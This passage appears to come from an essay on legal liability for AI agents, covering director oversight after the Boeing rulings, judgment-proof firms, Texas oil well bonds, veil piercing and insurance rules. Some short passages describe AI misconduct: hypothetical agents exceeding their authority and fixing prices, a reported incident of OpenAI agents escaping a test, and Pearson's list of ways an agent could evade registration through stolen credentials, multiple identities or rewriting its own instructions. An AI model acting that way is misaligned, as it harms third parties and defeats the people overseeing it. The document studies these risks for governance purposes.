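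On 13 August 2026 the same judge dismissed the claims. Zurn (2026) explained in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* that this time the board had discussed safety at every meeting, and its safety committee had met at least 23 times in two and a half years. Much of the directors' defence came from the reforms that had settled the first suit.

The shareholders had to argue that the directors ignored warnings, and they filled 95 pages with examples from the board's reports. Zurn agreed with Boeing that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is". According to Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026), a warning counts only if it clearly signals lawbreaking or coming damage to the company and closely relates to the harm that followed, and the directors consciously ignore it.

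The examples failed for different reasons. Reports of inexperienced workers and defective parts described business risks, which directors may weigh as they see fit. Reports of debris left inside aircraft described a real hazard, but one unrelated to the missing bolts. The directors also knew that the regulator had sent Boeing violation notices, but the shareholders did not show that the directors knew the notices concerned problems with records of removed parts, the same failure that led to the accident.

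The reports that came closest to a warning were about "stamping", in which workers certified steps as complete when they had not followed the requirements. According to a 2023 report, two years of corrective work had not produced "meaningful improvement". Zurn still found no bad faith, because managers were investigating the causes, retraining staff and telling the board about it.

The shareholders also argued that the board had approved production targets that Boeing could not meet safely or legally. Zurn treated the targets as a business decision and noted that Boeing had delayed them when problems arose. She contrasted this with a case against the coal company Massey Energy, whose chief executive had allegedly flouted mine safety laws to save money. A director who knowingly makes a company break the law for profit is disloyal to it.

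Nelles, Traps and colleagues, in *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*, recommend clear committee responsibilities, routes for escalating problems, and records of what the board did about them. Their firm represented Boeing and the directors, so they naturally present the ruling as a reward for good governance. The ruling could also reward boards for good paperwork. A board could be fairly safe from liability for years if it received quarterly reports that its AI agents kept exceeding their authority and that engineers were working on the problem.

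### An invented board that relies on AI agents

Suppose a furniture retailer's directors let AI agents choose suppliers, place orders and set prices without human approval. The table applies the Delaware test to five ways this could go wrong.

| What the directors did | What happened | Likely result for the directors |
|---|---|---|
| Compared the agents with human buyers, recorded their reasons and reviewed the results every quarter | The agents bought $30 million of garden furniture that nobody wanted | No liability, because this was a business decision |
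| Arranged no reports on whether the agents obeyed the law | The agents fixed prices with a competitor's agents, and the company paid a $50 million fine | Exposed for having no reporting system |
| Learned from the company's lawyers that the agents were fixing prices, and did nothing | The company paid the same fine | Exposed for ignoring a warning |
| Received the same warning, ordered a technical fix and asked for a progress report | The fix failed, and the company paid the same fine | Probably no liability |
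| Received the same warning and kept the agents because the extra profit exceeded the likely fine | The company paid the same fine | Exposed for knowingly breaking the law |

The directors who received no reports might still avoid liability. *Marchand* and the first Boeing case concerned products that could kill customers, and a court might consider competition law less central to a furniture shop than safety was to those companies. Even a brief annual report on the agents' compliance would make it harder to prove that the directors had made no attempt at oversight.

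None of these results would change if a person had approved each price, or if human buyers had fixed the prices themselves. Under the duty of oversight, directors are liable for ignoring a serious legal risk, so autonomous operation matters only if it creates or hides such a risk.

Replacing employees with AI agents could easily hide a problem from a company's directors. At Boeing, employees noticed problems and complained, though the board never heard them. A retailer that replaces its buyers with agents loses the people who might have reported something odd about the prices. Its directors would need another way to find out, such as software that checks the agents' messages or a manager who reviews a sample of their deals.

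A company can be clearly careless without its directors being liable for failing to oversee it. In OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, a negligence claim against the company could rest on the staff's decision to let a test continue after an alarm. A claim against the directors would depend more on whether the company had a way of telling them about such alarms, and on what they did if they were told.

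### When AI does the monitoring

A board could also use AI to monitor the AI agents. Matera argues in *Algorithmic Oversight* that this changes the evidence in an oversight case but not the legal standard. If the monitoring software misses a violation, that alone cannot prove the directors acted in bad faith, because they cannot consciously ignore a warning they never received.

But directors might ignore what Matera calls "second-order red flags", which are signs that the monitor itself has stopped working. Suppose the furniture retailer's monitor reports about 12 suspicious prices every month. Then sales double and customers begin complaining about overcharging, but the monitor still reports 12. If the directors see those figures and do nothing, shareholders would have a much better argument than if the monitor had missed a violation.

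Matera recommends putting a manager in charge of the monitoring system, reporting regularly to the board, and periodically reviewing how well the system performs. Directors may rely on managers, experts and software suppliers, but they must reconsider from time to time whether that reliance is reasonable. Matera's approach is somewhat stricter than the view in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* that a good enough tool may need no added human checks, but it still requires only a few people. If a company spends $1 million a year on such oversight and does a million jobs, the cost is $1 per job, compared with the $40 that autonomous operation saved in the earlier invented example.

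The Court of Chancery held in a 2023 case about McDonald's that senior managers also owe duties of oversight within their own areas, though Matera notes that this extension remains debated. Replacing managers with AI would reduce the number of people who owe the duty, but at least one would remain, because Delaware law requires a board to have at least one director and every director to be a natural person.

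This remains a prediction. In May, Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026) found in *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* that no Delaware court had yet ruled on a claim that directors failed to oversee AI risks. Lawyers are already advising boards as if such claims will come. In *AI in the Boardroom*, Bafus, Bell and Grasso tell directors to set up and monitor AI governance wherever AI is a mission-critical risk. That advice applies whether a company's staff direct the AI or let it run alone.

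### Who pays and who receives the money

Damages in a derivative suit go to the company because the claim belongs to it. The $237.5 million settlement over the 737 MAX therefore went to Boeing, not to the families of the 346 people who died. Families and airlines received money from Boeing through other cases. By 2020 Boeing had estimated its costs from the crashes at more than $22.5 billion, so the settlement covered about 1 percent of them.

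The claim covers only the company's loss, so it cannot make up for harm the company never paid for. Suppose the furniture retailer's purchasing agent buys bunk beds that collapse, causing $100 million of injuries. If customers recover only $40 million, shareholders can sue the directors for roughly that amount, plus any lost business. Even if the shareholders win everything and insurers pay, the retailer gets its $40 million back while the customers still bear $60 million of the harm. A successful suit can therefore leave the company paying for less of the harm than before, at least until the insurer raises its premium.

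Insurance also reduces the financial risk to directors. Delaware law generally prevents a company from reimbursing its directors for damages they owe to it, so directors depend on insurance to cover them. Some insurers now write AI exclusions into directors' policies. These could remove that protection and would then probably make directors more cautious about any use of AI.

Directors can also lose their seats and reputations. Eight of the 13 who were on Boeing's board at the time of the crashes were due to have left by January 2022, according to the Associated Press. The board also replaced Muilenburg with Calhoun as chief executive, but let Muilenburg keep share awards worth about $38.6 million. Directors may worry more about their reputations than about damages, but harm to a reputation depends on publicity, which a plane crash attracts and thousands of small pricing errors may not.

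### Whether duties to shareholders favour automation

Directors' duties could also encourage companies to automate. If autonomous operation saves $40 a job and the company pays for little of the extra harm, keeping people in charge reduces profit. Directors are supposed to serve shareholders' interests, so the law may seem to require them to automate. Such a requirement would strengthen the competitive pressure described by Critch and by Kulveit and colleagues.

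The law requires much less than that, because the business judgment rule also protects a board that declines. Directors could reasonably decide that customers prefer people, that agents are not yet reliable enough, or that an accident would cost more than the savings. A court would not check whether they were right. To win, shareholders would have to show something like corporate waste, which Zurn described in 2021 as an exchange so one-sided that no business person of sound judgment could approve it.

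Zurn applied that standard to the shareholders' complaint that Boeing had let Muilenburg keep his share awards after he misled regulators and the board. She dismissed this part of their claim because the directors could reasonably have wanted to avoid more bad publicity. A court that defers to that decision would be very unlikely to object to directors paying people to check an AI system's work.

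The board does need a reason for keeping human managers that is connected to the company's interests. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), the Court of Chancery struck down a takeover defence that Craigslist's directors had adopted to preserve the site's public-spirited culture rather than to benefit its shareholders. Directors who announced that they were keeping human managers purely to protect human influence over the economy, at shareholders' expense, would risk a similar ruling. They could avoid most of that risk by citing customer trust or legal risk, or by converting the company into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance profit against other goals.

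Shareholders have stronger ways of pressing for automation than suing. They can vote directors out, sell their shares to a bidder who promises to cut staff, or tie executives' pay to earnings. The business judgment rule lets a board keep people in charge, but it does not protect directors from these pressures, so the board still has to persuade investors that keeping people in charge is worth the cost.

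Delaware would also struggle to make directors favour human direction. Skadden's *Delaware Court Reaffirms Deference to Directors* (2026) notes that other states are trying to attract Delaware's companies by arguing that it is not friendly enough to directors. If Delaware made directors personally liable for autonomous operation, some companies would probably move, much as Critch's automated companies favour countries with looser rules.

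### Directors in Europe after the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act does not regulate company boards, and each member state has its own law on directors' duties. But Montagnani and Passador (2026), in *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0*, argue that the Act's rules on documentation, risk assessment and human oversight will raise expectations of directors whose companies use AI. They think courts should defer to directors only where AI supports human judgment and does not replace it. On that view, a board that adopted an AI system's strategy without examining it would lose the courts' deference, even if it kept excellent records.

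This would come closer than Delaware law to holding directors responsible for autonomy itself. However, it is an argument about when deference is justified, and European courts have not adopted it as a rule. Montagnani and Passador also worry that the Act could lead to oversight for show, with documents replacing judgment. The second Boeing ruling raises a similar concern.

The Act's human oversight requirement covers only "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring and lending. It would apply to an agent that screened the furniture retailer's job applicants, but probably not to the agents that buy its sofas and set their prices. Even for high-risk systems, the Act generally requires that people be able to understand, override and stop the AI, not that they approve each decision. A company could meet that requirement with one employee monitoring the system and still operate autonomously.

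## Texas oil wells and firms that could not pay for their damage

Boeing survived the enormous cost of the 737 MAX crashes. A much smaller firm that caused the same harm would pay what it had and close, and the victims would bear the remaining losses. Some of the best evidence on how such judgment-proof firms behave comes from Texas, where thousands of small oil and gas producers ran wells that could cause more harm than the producers could pay for. In 2002 the state began requiring all of them to post a bond.

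### Why a poor firm skips a precaution that a rich firm takes

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, modelled a firm with assets y that might cause an accident with harm h. The firm chooses its level of care, x, measured in dollars. More care lowers the chance of an accident, p(x). Under strict liability the firm pays for the whole harm if it can, and otherwise loses everything it has. It therefore chooses x to minimise

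x + p(x) × min(h, y)

where min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the firm's assets. The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x) × h, so a firm that owns less than h has too little reason to be careful.

Suppose two firms each have a 5 percent chance per year of causing $1 million of harm, and a $20,000 precaution would cut that chance to 1 percent.

| Invented example, expected cost per year | Firm with $2 million | Firm with $100,000 |
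|---|---|---|
| Without the precaution | $50,000 | $5,000 |
| With the precaution | $30,000 | $21,000 |

The precaution prevents $40,000 of expected harm at either firm. It saves the rich firm $20,000 but costs the poor firm an extra $16,000. Only firms with more than $500,000 save money by taking it.

Negligence gives firms a slightly stronger incentive to take the precaution. Under this rule, a firm that takes it owes nothing for accidents, so the firm compares the $20,000 cost with 5 percent of its assets. The precaution is worth taking for any firm with more than $400,000. A firm with $450,000 would take it under negligence but not under strict liability. Shavell shows that negligence has this advantage generally.

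A lack of assets can also make autonomous operation the cheaper choice. In the original invented example, the $70 of expected harm from an autonomous job could be a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $70,000 accident. Suppose human direction makes the same accident rarer. A firm with $28,000 in assets can pay for only 40 percent of the damage, and at that share autonomous operation was cheaper. Human direction is cheaper only for a firm with more than about $51,000. Strict liability could therefore give a large firm a reason to keep its people while a small competitor replaces them.

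Insurance would cover the damage that poor firms can't pay for, if they bought it. Shavell gives the example of someone with $30,000 who could owe $100,000. Seven-tenths of this person's premium for full cover would go toward losses they wouldn't have to pay if uninsured. Below a certain level of assets, even people who dislike risk don't buy insurance, and a firm that cares only about its average costs doesn't buy it at all. A legal requirement to insure would solve this, but if the insurer can't observe the firm's precautions, moral hazard could make the firm even less careful than before.

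### When a nearly insolvent firm spends too much on care

Beard (1990), in *Bankruptcy and Care Choice*, found that a firm at risk of bankruptcy may also take too much care. Shavell's model treats care as effort, which leaves the firm's assets untouched. If care costs cash, claimants cannot collect the money the firm has already spent on it. A firm that would go bankrupt in an accident then minimises

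x + p(x) × (y − x)

Spending an extra dollar on care costs the firm only 1 − p(x) dollars, because with probability p(x) that dollar would have gone to claimants anyway.

A hypothetical firm has $900,000 and a 30 percent chance of causing $1 million of harm. A $10,000 precaution would lower the chance to 29.05 percent. This prevents $9,500 of expected harm, less than the precaution's price, so a firm that could pay for all the harm would decline it. The poorer firm expects to lose $270,000 without the precaution and $268,545 with it, so it buys the precaution, largely with money that claimants might otherwise have received. Beard concludes that richer firms are not always more careful than poorer ones.

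This effect requires an accident that is both ruinous and likely. If the chance of an accident were 1 in 1,000, only about $10 of the $10,000 would otherwise have gone to claimants on average, so the firm would pay nearly the full price of the precaution while still ignoring the harm it couldn't pay for. Starting from the level of care that is best for society, a firm has a reason to spend more only if its remaining assets cover more than a fraction 1 − p(x) of the harm, where p(x) is the chance of an accident. That threshold is 70 percent when the chance is 30 percent, but 99.9 percent when it is 1 in 1,000. Shavell noted the effect in a footnote and thought it unimportant. That seems right for rare disasters, and a firm with a 30 percent chance of ruin each year is unlikely to last long anyway.

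### The Texas bond requirement

An oil well that has stopped producing can leak methane and contaminate groundwater until it is plugged. Plugging typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000 per well, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026). That was a lot of money for many Texas producers. Before the new rule, a fifth of them had annual revenue below about $27,000, and four-fifths had less than about $1.05 million, as Boomhower reports in the *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”*. The same appendix puts the cost of contaminating one water source at roughly $4.3 million.

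The Texas legislature passed the bond requirement in June 2001, and from March 2002 each producer had to comply when it next renewed its annual operating licence. The bond is a guarantee, often bought from an insurer, that pays the state if the producer fails to clean up. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), insurers based the premium on a producer's safety record and its ability to cover environmental costs. A small firm with a bad record therefore had to pay in advance for damage it could previously have avoided paying for by going bankrupt.

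Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied the effects of requiring bonds, using records on 10,489 producers from the Railroad Commission, which regulates oil and gas in Texas. The commission had assigned each firm's renewal month, so Boomhower could compare the output of firms that already had to be bonded with that of firms that did not yet have to be, in the same month and at the same oil price. He also used Louisiana's producers as a comparison group to check that a national shock had not caused the changes.

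| Share of producers leaving the industry | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth of firms | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

These years run from March to February, so 2002 is the year the bond took effect. Many small firms left that year, while the largest firms hardly reacted. The rule raised the overall exit rate by 7.5 percentage points relative to Louisiana. Exits then fell below their 2001 level, which suggests some firms that left in 2002 would have closed within a few years anyway.

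Many small firms sold their wells instead of shutting them down. Among the smallest three-fifths of producers, 15.6 percent of leases (the rights to produce from a site) changed operator that year, compared with 9 percent in the surrounding years. For their most productive leases, the share rose from 3.9 to 12.8 percent. The transfers clustered around the month when each seller had to renew its licence. Most of the production went to larger firms with better environmental records.

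### What happened to the damage

An orphan well is one that its operator has abandoned without plugging it. Firms leaving the industry orphaned about 16 wells a month before the requirement applied to them and about three a month afterward. Orphan wells per lease operated by departing firms fell by 65 percent. Violations of water-protection rules fell by about 25 percent across the industry and by 33 percent among the smallest four-fifths of firms. Blowouts, in which a well erupts out of control, fell by 69 percent per active drilling rig, or by 51 percent when Boomhower used Louisiana for comparison.

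The result for orphan wells is the most convincing, because the records link every well to the firm that left it. Boomhower measured the change in violations from June 2001, months before anyone needed a bond, so the rule could have caused the whole drop only if firms were already preparing for it. Blowouts are rare, and about half of the blowout records lack the identifier needed to match them reliably to a firm.

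Oil and gas output among the smallest 80 percent of firms fell by about 5 percent. That drop is too small to explain a 65 percent fall in orphan wells, so most of the improvement must have come from more careful operation and from wells passing to better operators. Some high-cost production stopped, but Boomhower thinks that production may have done more harm than it was worth.

Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that such rules can exclude firms that have few assets but would be worth having in the industry. The Texas rule probably excluded some of these firms. But a producer could buy a bond without owning enough assets to cover all the damage it might cause, and the American Economic Association reports that the drillers with the worst environmental records were the ones that left.

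Boomhower's theoretical model helps explain why those firms had survived for so long. A small firm that can go bankrupt avoids part of the cost of accidents, so it can outbid a better-equipped firm for a drilling site. An AI firm with little capital could undercut a human-directed competitor in the same way, even if its agents were no cheaper once all the harm they caused was counted.

### Wells that still end up with nobody to plug them

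The bonds that Texas requires from oil well operators covered only a sixth of the state's cleanup costs in 2015, according to the Pulitzer Center (2021). Mother Jones (2025) reports that Texas has more than 10,000 orphan wells, and Cowan (2026), in *Liability for Texas orphan wells soars*, puts the cost of dealing with them at $202 million. If a well costs $100,000 to plug and the bond is worth $25,000, an operator with no other assets can abandon the well and leave the state to pay the remaining $75,000. The University of Michigan's Ford School says that state bond requirements are often too low to encourage companies to plug their wells.

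Owners can also sell a well before the cleanup is due. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) followed hundreds of thousands of wells in Texas and three other states from 1992 to 2023. Wells that earned little were especially likely to be sold, usually to a smaller firm. Five years after a sale, an idle well was 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged than one that had not been sold.

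Some of these sales make economic sense, because a small firm with low costs can keep an old well running longer. Wells sold to small firms were more likely to remain in production, though they produced less. But wells held by or sold to small firms were the least likely to be plugged. In 2002 the new bond had pushed wells towards larger firms. When the bond is small compared with the cost of plugging a well, the seller has a reason to look for a buyer that will never pay to plug it.

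### Moving dangerous work into small companies

A rich company can also avoid liability by hiring a poor one. Suppose a chemical manufacturer worth $500 million needs its tanks cleaned, and the work has a 10 percent chance of causing $50 million of cancer claims twenty years later. If its own employees do the cleaning, its expected liability is $5 million. A contractor worth $100,000 expects to lose at most $10,000, so it can charge much less even if it protects its workers less. Companies are usually not vicariously liable for independent contractors, so liability can lead the manufacturer to outsource the cleaning without making it any safer.

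Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, argue that firms are most tempted to avoid liability when damages are large and appear long after exposure. Large damages give a firm a strong reason to avoid paying, and the delay gives it many ways to do so. They ran a regression on the entry of small firms into the US economy between 1967 and 1980, a period that included a change in liability rules in the early 1970s. They link the rule change to a substantial shift in how many small corporations entered risky sectors, and suggest that large firms may have been spinning off their hazardous work.

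That evidence is indirect, because a new small company in a risky industry may have taken over a larger firm's dangerous work or may just have seen an opportunity. Brooks, of Northwestern University, later found that oil companies instead contracted out less after the *Exxon Valdez* spill increased their liability. Brooks explains that a contractor with little to lose takes less care and has more accidents. Some of the resulting liability can return to the company that hired it, and this can cost the company more than it saved by contracting out.

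*Accidents Waiting to Happen* compares accidental pollution releases across US states that adopted strict liability at different times. Strict liability made releases rarer and less severe, but this effect appears only when the analysis accounts for the possibility that releases also influence which states adopt it. Small firms may have specialised in riskier processes, but their number did not necessarily grow.

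A company therefore has the most reason to move work to a small vendor when victims cannot hold the company itself liable. A bank that paid a tiny vendor to run its customer service with AI agents would still owe its customers whatever its contracts promised, but someone who had no contract with the bank might be able to sue only the vendor.

### How an AI-run firm differs from an oil producer

An AI-run firm could be even cheaper to set up than a small oil company. It needs few staff and can rent its computing power, so its owners can withdraw most of the profits and leave little for a court to seize. If claims bankrupted the firm, its owners might start another with similar software.

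The harm can also come late or stay hidden, as it does with a leaking well. An AI accountant might misread a tax rule for two years, and its clients might learn of the mistake only when the tax authority audits them, by which time the firm may have closed. Shavell's model applies whether people or AI run the firm, and so does a bond requirement like the one in Texas. The bond makes firms pay towards harm they could otherwise avoid paying for, so it would make autonomous operation costlier than human-directed services only where autonomous firms have less money or do more damage.

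Texas could also enforce its bond rule in ways that would mostly be unavailable to a regulator of AI firms. Inspectors could visit wells, which stay in one place. Producers had to renew a state licence each year, so the Railroad Commission could demand the bond at renewal, and it could shut down production at sites that broke the rules. An AI-run firm can serve customers in Texas from another state or country, and most lines of business require no permit that covers the use of AI. Even if an inspector found the firm's office, they might learn very little there about what its AI agents had done.

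Losses caused by an AI-run firm are also harder to estimate. An insurer can roughly estimate the cost of plugging a producer's wells from their number and depth, but there is no comparable limit on the damage an AI agent could do with access to a client's bank account or computer systems. Texas also has a claim on an insolvent producer's assets that ranks ahead of secured lenders, whereas people injured by an AI-run firm would normally be paid only after the firm's secured lenders.

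The Texas approach would be easiest to apply to activities that already need a licence. California, for example, requires a licence to run driverless cars and makes companies show that they can pay some damages. Someone would first have to find an unlicensed AI firm and make it register. Several of the remedies that legal scholars have proposed for AI face the same difficulty.

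## AI firms with too little to lose

An AI business may have as little money as the smallest Texas oil producers and, unlike them, no physical site for a regulator to inspect. The most ordinary example is a start-up or shell company that rents its computing power, employs nobody and keeps a few thousand dollars in the bank. A court could probably identify its owners, but limited liability protects them from the company's debts, so they can lose only what they invested.

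An agent may also have no owner that a court can reach. Pearson's *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* describes several ways this could happen. The owner might die, disappear or live in a country such as North Korea. The agent might start other agents, which start more, until nobody can connect the last one to a person. Some people also release agents on purpose. AI agents cannot legally own assets today, so someone harmed by an ownerless agent would have nothing to collect.

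A large developer can pay for almost any ordinary accident, but a catastrophe could cost more than the whole company is worth. In that case the developer is judgment-proof too. It loses everything whether the catastrophe costs twice the company's value or 20 times, so it has no extra financial reason to prevent the worse one.

### Whether the largest developers could pay

OpenAI's reported $300 million of insurance is best treated as an unconfirmed upper estimate, and it is now more than a year old. The figure comes from a single Financial Times report of October 2025, according to Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic eye investor funds to settle AI lawsuits, FT reports* (2025). People familiar with the policy said it covered up to $300 million, but another person said the true figure was significantly lower. All of them agreed that the cover fell far short of OpenAI's potential losses, according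 to Insurance Journal (2025).

That much insurance is three times the cost of the computing power that Hugging Face's chief executive requested, but only a fifth of a settlement like Anthropic's. OpenAI also faces copyright lawsuits. According to EconoFact, it is unclear how much of the settlement Anthropic is paying directly.

Companies can also pay claims from their own money. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* reports that OpenAI was considering insuring itself out of roughly $60 billion of investor funds. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout asks whether developers could pay an unexpected $20 billion, about the most liability insurance a company can buy. Based on their finances in mid-2025, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily have paid, but start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere could not. OpenAI and Anthropic might have raised the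 money from investors, or their investors might have fled.

Anthropic's value has since risen many times over, so it too now looks able to pay $20 billion. But a developer's shares would probably collapse after its AI caused a disaster, so its value the day before is a poor guide to what victims could collect.

Trout was surprised to conclude that a lack of assets is not the main reason large developers might be careless. He doubts that the chief executives of OpenAI and xAI would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident. He worries more about the race for market share, founders' overconfidence, and companies' reluctance to fund safety research that would also benefit their competitors. If he is right, making sure that developers can pay for accidents would solve only part of the problem.

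### What customers can demand and strangers cannot

Companies have reasons to be careful even if nobody sues them. Trout argues that market pressure does much more to prevent harm to a firm's customers than harm to third parties. Customers can pay less for an unreliable service or leave. Business customers can also ask for proof of insurance, and so can a bank before it opens an account or a platform before it lists a product. A start-up with no assets may therefore need a policy to find work.

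Suppose a company with $50,000 in assets uses AI agents to collect unpaid rent for landlords. The landlords worry that it will lose their money, so they hire it only after seeing an insurance certificate. An agent confuses a tenant with a stranger of the same name and reports the debt as the stranger's, and the stranger loses a job offer worth $80,000. The stranger never chose this company and had no chance to ask about its insurance. The policy the landlords required helps the stranger only if it also covers harm to third parties, and the landlords have little reason to insist on that unless the stranger could sue them too.

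In 2025, Trout illustrated a catastrophic accident to third parties with an AI model that escapes during testing and commits several major cybercrimes. OpenAI's agents did something similar, on a smaller scale, the following July. CSIS points out that Hugging Face had little leverage over OpenAI because it had no contract with the company.

The prospect of future profits may also make a start-up careful. The economists Evans and Gilpatric, whose model Trout discusses, point out that a bankrupt firm loses those profits as well as its current assets. A company with $50,000 in the bank that expects to earn $5 million has a good reason to avoid a ruinous lawsuit. But many start-ups are more likely to fail from lack of sales than from a lawsuit. Spending on safety makes that kind of failure more likely, and in the model such firms take even less care than their lack of assets alone would lead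 them to take.

None of this applies to an ownerless agent that can change its name after every accident, but such an agent still needs somebody to supply its computing power. A large developer cares about its reputation and its investors, but it may also expect a government rescue if the economy has come to depend on its services. Trout calls this expectation "charity hazard".

### Reaching the owners' money

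When a company cannot pay, a court can sometimes "pierce the corporate veil" and make its owners pay. The New York case *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966) shows how difficult that is. A taxi ran down Walkovszky, a pedestrian. The taxi belonged to a company that owned two taxis and carried only the $10,000 of insurance per taxi that state law required. William Carlton owned shares in ten such companies, which allegedly operated as one business.

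New York's highest court refused to make Carlton pay merely because each company had so little money. If the $10,000 insurance minimum was too low, the court said, the legislature should raise it. Walkovszky had to allege that Carlton was really running the business as an individual. He did so in an amended complaint, which the courts allowed to proceed.

An owner could copy Carlton's structure very cheaply with AI. Ten companies could each run one agent on the same rented model, and an injured person might be able to collect from only one of them. An attempt to pierce the veil is most likely to succeed against an owner who mixes the companies' money with personal funds. It is much less likely to succeed against one who keeps careful accounts and withdraws the profits as regular dividends.

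Robert Thompson, a law professor, studied about 1,600 reported US cases in 1991 and found that courts pierced the corporate veil, holding shareholders liable for their company's debts, in roughly 40 percent of them, but in only 31 percent of tort cases. The lower rate for torts is odd, because a lender can check a company's finances before dealing with it and an injured pedestrian cannot. Thompson found no case in which a court had held the shareholders of a publicly traded company liable this way, so the remedy offers little against a large developer, and it is useless against an agent that has no owner to hold liable.

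*Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (Hansmann and Kraakman, 1991) proposed a stronger rule, under which shareholders would pay whatever tort damages the company could not, in proportion to their shares. If a company with $1 million owed $10 million, someone with 5 percent of the shares would owe $450,000. Before buying shares, investors would then want to know how the company supervised its AI agents.

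California made shareholders liable for their portion of a company's debts until 1931. For a large AI developer, a similar rule could give claimants access to far more money than the company has. But founders could borrow instead of selling shares, or place the shares with foreign investors and shell companies that would never pay. Collecting from millions of small shareholders after a catastrophe would also be slow.

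### Requiring capital or insurance

A legislature could instead require firms to show that they can pay damages before they start operating. Shavell (2005) compared two such requirements, minimum assets and compulsory liability insurance. The earlier invented example illustrates the difference. In it, a $20,000 precaution cut a firm's yearly chance of a $1 million accident from 5 percent to 1 percent.

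| Rule | Firm with $100,000 | Firm with $600,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No requirement | Skips the precaution | Takes the precaution |
| Must own $1 million | Cannot operate | Must find another $400,000 |
| Must insure fully, and the insurer can see the precaution | Takes it, because the premium falls from $50,000 to $10,000 | Takes it for the same reason |
| Must insure fully, but the insurer cannot see the precaution | Skips it and pays a $50,000 premium | Skips it and pays a $50,000 premium |

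An asset requirement makes firms careful because their own money is at stake, but it shuts out small firms. Insurance lets small firms operate, but if the insurer cannot see what they do, the firm with $600,000 becomes less careful than it was with no rule. More people would be harmed, although they would be compensated.

The last row describes much of the current AI insurance market, since insurers usually don't know whether a customer has people approving its agents' actions. An insurer with access to an agent's records would be closer to the row above. According to Trout, later work also suggests that insurance may be the better requirement where firms mainly control how large an accident is. A limit on an agent's spending, for example, reduces the size of a possible accident.

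Capital requirements have other weaknesses. Pearson compares them to a tax that pushes activity elsewhere if a government sets it too high. They can also miss some of a firm's risks. Pearson notes that the 2008 financial crisis showed many supposedly well-capitalized firms were less protected from losses than people had thought. A regulator would find it even harder to estimate the losses an AI agent could cause other people.

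A firm can meet an insurance requirement and still have too little insurance to cover the harm it causes. Carlton's companies carried the $10,000 of cover that New York required, and this helped them because the court treated that amount as the legislature's decision about how much was enough. A low requirement for AI firms could protect their owners in the same way.

Neither requirement would make a firm pay more just for being autonomous unless it were designed to. Like the Texas bond, each would help human-directed firms mainly where their autonomous competitors have less money or do more damage.

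### Registering agents and seizing their assets

These rules depend on a regulator knowing who has to follow them. Werbach (2026) proposes in *Agents, Inc* a public register of AI agents with three tiers. Basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier. Standard registration gives it a defined legal form and some legal protection, with limited liability as an incentive to register and veil-piercing as a backstop. Full registration also requires a bond, like the one Texas oil producers must post, and an agreed way to settle disputes.

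Registration would make it easier to identify who is behind an agent and would give insurers a record to use in setting premiums. But Werbach's system is meant to work without government mandates, and the operators with the most to hide have the least reason to join. Offering limited liability as a reward is also risky, because it lets a company with few assets leave its victims unpaid. The system's effect would depend largely on the size of the bond and on whether customers refused to deal with agents that had not posted one.

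Pearson considers a harsher version for agents with no owner. An agent would have to register and post capital before it could buy computing power, and anyone who dealt with an unregistered agent could become liable for what it did. The idea is modelled on maritime law. Shruti Rajagopalan, a researcher at the Mercatus Center, explains that a court can arrest and sell a ship to pay a claim even if the owner is bankrupt, abroad or unknown. An AI agent is harder to sell, since anyone may be able to copy the software, so claims would have to be paid from the posted capital instead.

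Making the other party liable matters most for competition between firms. In the earlier invented example, an autonomous job cost $60 to run and caused $70 of expected harm. A business that hired an ownerless agent might pay about $60 and leave strangers to bear the harm, while a human-directed competitor that paid for all the harm it caused would spend $115. If the law made the business liable for the harm the agent caused, its cost would rise to $130, more than the competitor's. Of these remedies, this one comes closest to charging for autonomy itself, though only for autonomy in its most extreme form.

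Pearson lists many ways around such a system:

- An agent could use privately owned hardware, stolen credentials or a provider that ignores the rules.
- It could pay a person to open accounts in their name.
- It could spread its activities over several registered identities, so that losing one hardly mattered.
- It might rewrite its own instructions so that fines no longer influenced it.

The scheme is also circular, because an agent would have to earn or borrow money before it could register. Pearson explores the idea without recommending it, and expects it to work mainly on agents already inclined to follow the law. Compensation is the more solid benefit, because the money an agent has already posted is available to the people it harms, whatever the agent wants.

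### How the Price-Anderson Act works

Nuclear power is the most developed precedent for a catastrophe at a large AI company. In the 1950s, private insurers would not cover the full risk of a reactor accident, and companies would not build reactors without a limit on their liability. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 and has since extended it to 2065. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains how the law deals with an accident at a large commercial reactor.

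1. The owner must carry the most liability insurance available, currently $500 million per site.
2. If the damage exceeds that, the owners of all 95 reactors in the pool share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. A surcharge of 5 percent can raise this to about $166 million.
3. Together these layers provide about $16.3 billion, which is also the limit on the industry's liability. Congress decides whether victims receive any more.

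The Act also makes the reactor's owner liable for all the damages that courts award to the public, so a family with contaminated land does not have to work out whether the operator or the maker of a faulty valve was to blame. After a severe release of radiation, the owner must also give up most of its legal defences.

| Invented $20 billion accident at one reactor | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
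| First layer | The site's insurer | $500 million |
| Second layer | Owners of all 95 reactors | $15.76 billion |
| Remainder | Nobody, unless Congress finds the money | $3.74 billion |

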